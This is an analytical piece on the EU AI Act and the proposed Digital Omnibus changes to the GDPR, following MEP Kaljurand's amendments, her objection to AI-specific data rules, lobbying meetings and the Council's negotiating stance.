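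Under the final Act, a council that uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit must carry out an assessment, but a private company that uses AI to sort job applications need not. The Act also requires the assessment to cover less, and drops the six-week consultation and the explicit duty not to proceed. The consultation could have heavily burdened a small company with an ordinary recruitment tool. The duty not to proceed was more valuable, because without it an organisation can describe a serious harm, send the form to the authorities and start using the system anyway.

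**Human oversight.** She also wanted the people who supervise high-risk systems to be qualified, free from outside influence and able to "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". The Act requires them to have competence, training, authority and support, but not independence. Her wording would have been hard to apply in a police force, where officers work under orders. Still, it addressed a real problem, since an officer who knows a superior wants an arrest may be reluctant to overrule the system. The Act did adopt the substance of another of her amendments, a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, with special rules for police.

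### Systems without a fixed purpose

The Commission's proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended purpose. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a model that can write a poem, summarise a police file or assess a loan application. A developer could avoid many of the proposal's duties by not specifying a high-risk purpose.

Kaljurand's amendments defined "artificial intelligence systems with indeterminate uses" as systems whose provider has set no specific and limited purpose. The provider would have had to consider foreseeable uses and misuses, and the risks to health, legal status, fundamental rights and equal access to services. If this analysis showed that the system was high-risk, the system would have had to meet the high-risk requirements.

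The amendments came more than five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although the governments in the Council were already discussing general-purpose AI. She was right that intended purpose was a poor basis for regulating such systems. But almost any capable general-purpose model has some foreseeable high-risk use, so her approach might have made nearly all of them high-risk. The company that would bear the duties would also have decided whether they applied.

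The final Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, such as a recruitment tool, takes on the high-risk duties for that use.

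### Live facial recognition

None of the 33 amendments deals directly with police use of live facial recognition in public, the best-known dispute over the Act. Kaljurand's name is on a proposed definition of biometric identification, which compares one person with many others in a database. An airport gate that checks a traveller against his own passport makes a one-to-one comparison instead. She also wanted to classify some biometric tools as high-risk instead of banning them. One example is cameras that check whether a worker is alert enough to operate safely.

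Kaljurand's Social Democrats and the Greens already supported a ban on AI facial recognition in public crowds when the liberal Renew group joined them, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Parliament adopted a complete ban on live biometric identification in public spaces in June 2023. Parltrack lists no speech by Kaljurand in the plenary debates on the policing resolution or the AI Act, no seat for her on Parliament's 2020–2022 special committee on AI, and no amendments by her to that committee's report.

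The amendment to the policing resolution is therefore the best evidence of her own position. It supported a ban on most facial recognition in public, but left open its use in specific police operations once certain conditions were met. This is less strict than the position Parliament adopted in 2023, and she may have moved towards her group's view by then.

When 40 members of Parliament asked the Commission to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the technology as a way to find missing children and criminal suspects. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member, objected in *AI proposal* that such systems wrongly report large numbers of innocent people.

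For example, suppose 100,000 people pass a station camera in a day and ten of them are on a watch list. The software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Police receive nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so more than nine out of ten alerts are wrong, even though the software correctly clears 99.9 per cent of the people who are not on the list.

False alerts may be acceptable in the search for a kidnapped child, since one may delay a stranger by a few minutes, while a missed alert could lead to the child's death. Better software would also make fewer errors. If it wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000, there would be about one false alert a day.

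The other main objection is that finding one person this way requires scanning everyone, and greater accuracy would not make that less intrusive. A city also has to install the cameras and software before a child goes missing, and after that only the law and the people enforcing it prevent other uses. The conditions in Kaljurand's 2020 amendment were mainly about rights, discrimination and public trust, so better software could satisfy some of them.

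The final Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public, with three groups of exceptions. The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026) reproduces them:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

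National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an urgent case, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. These rules reflect much of von der Leyen's argument, although the exception for suspects goes well beyond missing children. In 2026, Pernando Barrena Arza of the Left group was the only signatory of a proposal to delete all the exceptions.

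### The AI omnibus

The AI omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses listed in the Act, including policing, migration, employment and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A police force that uses AI to judge the reliability of evidence therefore has 16 more months to comply. The delay does not affect the bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on scraping facial images, which have applied since February 2025.

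In February 2026, Kaljurand and twelve other Social Democrats proposed adding a ban on AI systems that create sexual images, audio or video of people without their consent. Members from the Left to the conservatives tabled similar bans. The omnibus's ban on these "nudification" apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

A second, much broader part of the same amendment would have banned AI systems that depict serious violent crimes or help people commit them. The ban on helping with such crimes is easy to defend, but the ban on depicting them made no exception for fiction, so it could have covered a video tool that a film director uses to create a murder scene.

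## Why does she oppose special data protection rules for AI developers?

Kaljurand wants the same rules to apply to everyone who uses personal data in the same way, whether or not they are building an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would add some special rules for AI developers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Kaljurand is the rapporteur for the file in the civil liberties committee (LIBE), and Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European People's Party (EPP), is the rapporteur in the industry committee.

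### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The proposal is long. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it would also merge several data laws and reduce the number of cookie banners. Four changes matter most for AI and cybersecurity:

- A narrower definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would no longer count as personal for a company that has no means of finding out who the people are.
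- A new Article 88c of the GDPR, stating that companies may train and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest. This ground lets a company use personal data without consent, provided people's rights do not outweigh its interest.
- An exception for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in an AI system or its training data although the developer tried to keep it out.
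- A single EU channel for reporting cyber incidents and data breaches. At present, a hospital that loses patient records to hackers may have to tell one authority about the attack under NIS2 and another about the records under the GDPR.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on public web pages, including a forum where people discuss their illnesses under their real names. Under the current GDPR, the company first needs a legal ground. It cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so it would probably claim legitimate interest. A man who described his chemotherapy in 2012 to encourage other patients did not expect to help train a commercial product, which counts against the company. The company could improve its case by removing names and letting people object.

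The company also needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It might cover the man's own post, but not a woman's post about her brother's HIV, because her brother didn't make that information public himself. The company has no reliable way to tell such posts apart across billions of pages.

Article 88c would confirm that the company can rely on legitimate interest, but the company would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. It would also have to limit the data it selects, tell people more about what it does, and let anyone object without giving a reason. The new exception would cover the post about the brother if the company had tried to avoid collecting such posts. If it found the post, it would have to delete it or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model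 from repeating it. A company that chose the forum because it wanted health data, perhaps to build a symptom checker, could not use this exception.

The narrower definition could make all of this unnecessary. If the forum's owner replaced the names with codes and sold the posts, a buyer who could not identify the writers would not be handling personal data. In practice, free text is hard to anonymise. Someone who mentions a rare disease, a small village and three children may be recognisable without a name, and a search engine may find the original post.

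### Her objection

LIBE first discussed the package on 26 January 2026. Ermert reported in *Digital "Omnibus"* that Kaljurand asked whether AI models automatically process personal data more safely than other applications do. Andrews, in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, quotes her as concluding that the GDPR's technological neutrality "will no longer exist". Andrews links her remarks to the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI, and Ermert to AI companies' use of sensitive data more generally, but her argument applies to both.

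Technological neutrality means that the GDPR regulates what people do with data, regardless of the tools they use, so that companies can't escape a rule by switching tools. An AI developer would get an exception for leftover health data, but a market research firm that used ordinary software to count how often the forum's members mentioned a drug would not. Yet the firm's table of totals is less likely to reveal the brother's diagnosis than a chatbot trained on the post.

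Ana Gallego Torres, who heads the Commission's justice department, replied that developing or running AI is not in itself a legitimate interest, and that a company would still have to justify its interest in the particular case. This answers the claim that Article 88c would make all AI training lawful, but not Kaljurand's question about sensitive data, because a legitimate interest alone has never been enough to use someone's medical history.

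The reply also makes the purpose of Article 88c less clear. The legal commentary *Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that companies can already claim a legitimate interest in developing AI, and that the result would still depend on the data, the purpose and the risks.

The weak point in her argument is that a developer cannot easily remove one sentence from a trained model, whereas a firm with a customer database can find a record and delete it. If regulators applied the ban on sensitive data literally, they might have to prohibit nearly every general-purpose model. Data protection authorities seem to accept that this is a problem. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on their joint opinion, records that they wanted the scope of the exception clarified rather than the exception removed.

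Lawmakers could solve this without mentioning AI by writing an exception for any large dataset that still contains some sensitive material despite serious efforts to exclude it. That would be technologically neutral, but it would also help data brokers, who have a weaker claim to special treatment, so a neutral law is not always the more protective one.

### What she and Salla drafted

A LIBE draft that circulated in early June is the best guide to Kaljurand's own aims. Tar (2026) reported in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* that the draft would delete several of the Commission's proposals for easing the GDPR. The draft also included broader protections for electronic communications and users' devices, and against online tracking.

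After negotiations between the two committees, a joint draft followed on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely keeping LIBE's safeguards on people's rights and on automated decisions, the parts Kaljurand was responsible for. The draft also adds new rules for data intermediaries (services that connect holders of data with people who want to use it), further oversight under the EU's Data Act, and some cybersecurity measures. These subjects belong mainly to the industry committee, so they probably came from Salla. However, both rapporteurs put their names to the whole text, and the word "largely" suggests that Kaljurand made some concessions on the GDPR.

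On 1 July, Kaljurand said that the reform should not change the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). She also criticised governments for failing to agree and warned that more delay could weaken the legislation. She and Salla presented their draft to the committees on 13 July.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, shares her view of the definition. White quotes him in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* as saying that the Commission's change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data." The existing definition is narrower than it may look, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for everyone who receives them. Keeping it would therefore still let companies argue, case by case,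 that they cannot identify anyone, but would not give them a general rule to that effect.

### The case for easier rules

Companies mainly want legal certainty. A developer has to choose its training data before it knows whether regulators will accept its reasons, and national authorities may disagree about what is allowed. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the binding text and lengthening the explanatory text. He thought this would give more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr warned that failing to make meaningful changes to the GDPR could significantly affect the AI sector.

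Article 88c would solve only part of this problem. It would make clear that developers may claim legitimate interest, as many already do, but not how regulators should weigh that interest against the rights of the man with cancer. Some people who want easier rules also dislike the article. *EU Digital Omnibus*, a position paper in the records of Estonia's justice ministry, calls it a restrictive "dual regime" with undefined conditions. Special rules for AI can be stricter than the general ones, so developers may have their own reasons to prefer neutrality.

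Salla makes a broader economic argument. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that on 1 October Salla called for a real deregulation agenda and said Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it let them use data. She accused the Social Democrats and others of not wanting to change the GDPR at all. She also wanted to bring European data into trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it.

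A day earlier, at an event held by the consumer organisation BEUC, Kaljurand had ruled out compromises on data protection. She said she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. This is too strong as an economic claim, because weaker privacy rules could make some companies more competitive even if the rules were a bad idea.

The Austrian privacy group noyb says in *AI*, a statement of October 2026, that special rules would mainly benefit large American firms, because most European companies have less data and capital. That is plausible for data that platforms such as Facebook have gathered from their own users. It is less convincing for public web pages, which a start-up in Tallinn can also collect, though it would still need the money to train a model.

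### Who sought to influence her

According to Parliament's list of her declared meetings, she had 38 on the Digital Omnibus between 14 January and 21 May 2026. Eighteen were with companies and trade associations, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, and the industry groups DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe. Nine were with campaign and consumer groups, and ten were with public bodies, including the Commission, data protection authorities, and the Polish and Estonian governments. The remaining entry has no name.

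Business had twice as many meetings with Kaljurand as campaigners did, although her public position is much closer to the campaigners'. The list of meetings shows who had access to her, but not whether they changed her mind. She met noyb three times, on 27 January, 7 April and 20 May, more often than any company. She made her argument about neutrality at the hearing the day before the first of these meetings, but noyb had already criticised the proposal publicly by then.

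That history matters for noyb's GDPR-Omnibus *Data Privacy Ranking*, published in October. The *Ranking* grades more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament on whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. Each score is the number of strengthening amendments minus the number of weakening ones. Kaljurand's Social Democrats scored +12, the EPP −224, and Salla herself −35.

The ranking comes from noyb, a campaign group that opposes much of the proposal. noyb decides for itself which amendments weaken privacy, and it counts a small change in wording the same as the removal of a right. The EPP also tabled far more amendments than any other group, but that does not fully explain the gap, because noyb judged that two-thirds of the EPP's amendments would weaken privacy, compared with about one in seven of the Social Democrats'. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the two rapporteurs'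 groups want different things. A group's total is poor evidence of what Kaljurand herself wants, which her drafts and statements show better.

### The Council's position

For part of 2026, EU governments seemed to agree with Kaljurand about AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April rejected Article 88c. Denmark objected in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), saying it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI without the article.

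On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that restored the rule as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, but would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. Sensitive data could remain in training material only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

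noyb's reading is harsher. It says the Council's text would make using personal data for AI automatically lawful. That goes too far if companies must still weigh the two sides. But noyb is right that one of the Council's safeguards adds little. The text refers to the GDPR's existing right to object, which a company can refuse if it has compelling reasons, whereas the Commission had proposed a right to object without conditions. On this point the governments' version protects people less than the original did.

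The Council kept the definition of personal data, as Kaljurand wanted, but it also added an Article 25a that could remove much of the protection she wanted the definition to provide. Under that article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. The buyer of the coded forum posts could therefore fall outside the GDPR. The GDPR would apply again if the buyer passed the posts to someone who could identify the writers.

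*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. According to Stroebele Romero, Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria had objected to the AI rule because it broke with technological neutrality, which is also Kaljurand's argument. Germany, by contrast, wanted to go further than the Council and exempt some companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. Kaljurand said in September that Germany had blocked a common position to push this idea, and that she hoped the others would reject it.

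Governments also rejected the single EU channel for cyber incidents and want one reporting point in each country. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would still benefit, because it could report the attack and the stolen records in one place. A company operating in ten countries would gain less, although White notes that the Council's text has provisions on cross-border reports. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authorities only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Kaljurand's reported criticism has focused on the GDPR's treatment of AI and personal data, not on these changes.

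### Where the file stands

In early December 2026, the two committees had not yet voted. Kaljurand said in September that she and Salla were working through more than 1,500 amendments, while other reports put the number at about 1,840. According to a draft mandate from the Council of the EU, EU leaders had asked for a deal before the end of 2026. The file will miss that deadline, because the committees plan to vote in time for Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and trilogues can begin only after that.

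Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, still defends the proposal. He said in November that simplification does not mean deregulation or weaker protection (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

Kaljurand may face a harder task in Parliament itself. The Social Democrats, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left together hold fewer than half the seats, so she needs other votes even if they all back her. The EPP can try to pass its own amendments with the groups to its right. To keep AI-specific rules out of Parliament's position, she will probably have to persuade some of Salla's colleagues or offer Salla something else in return.
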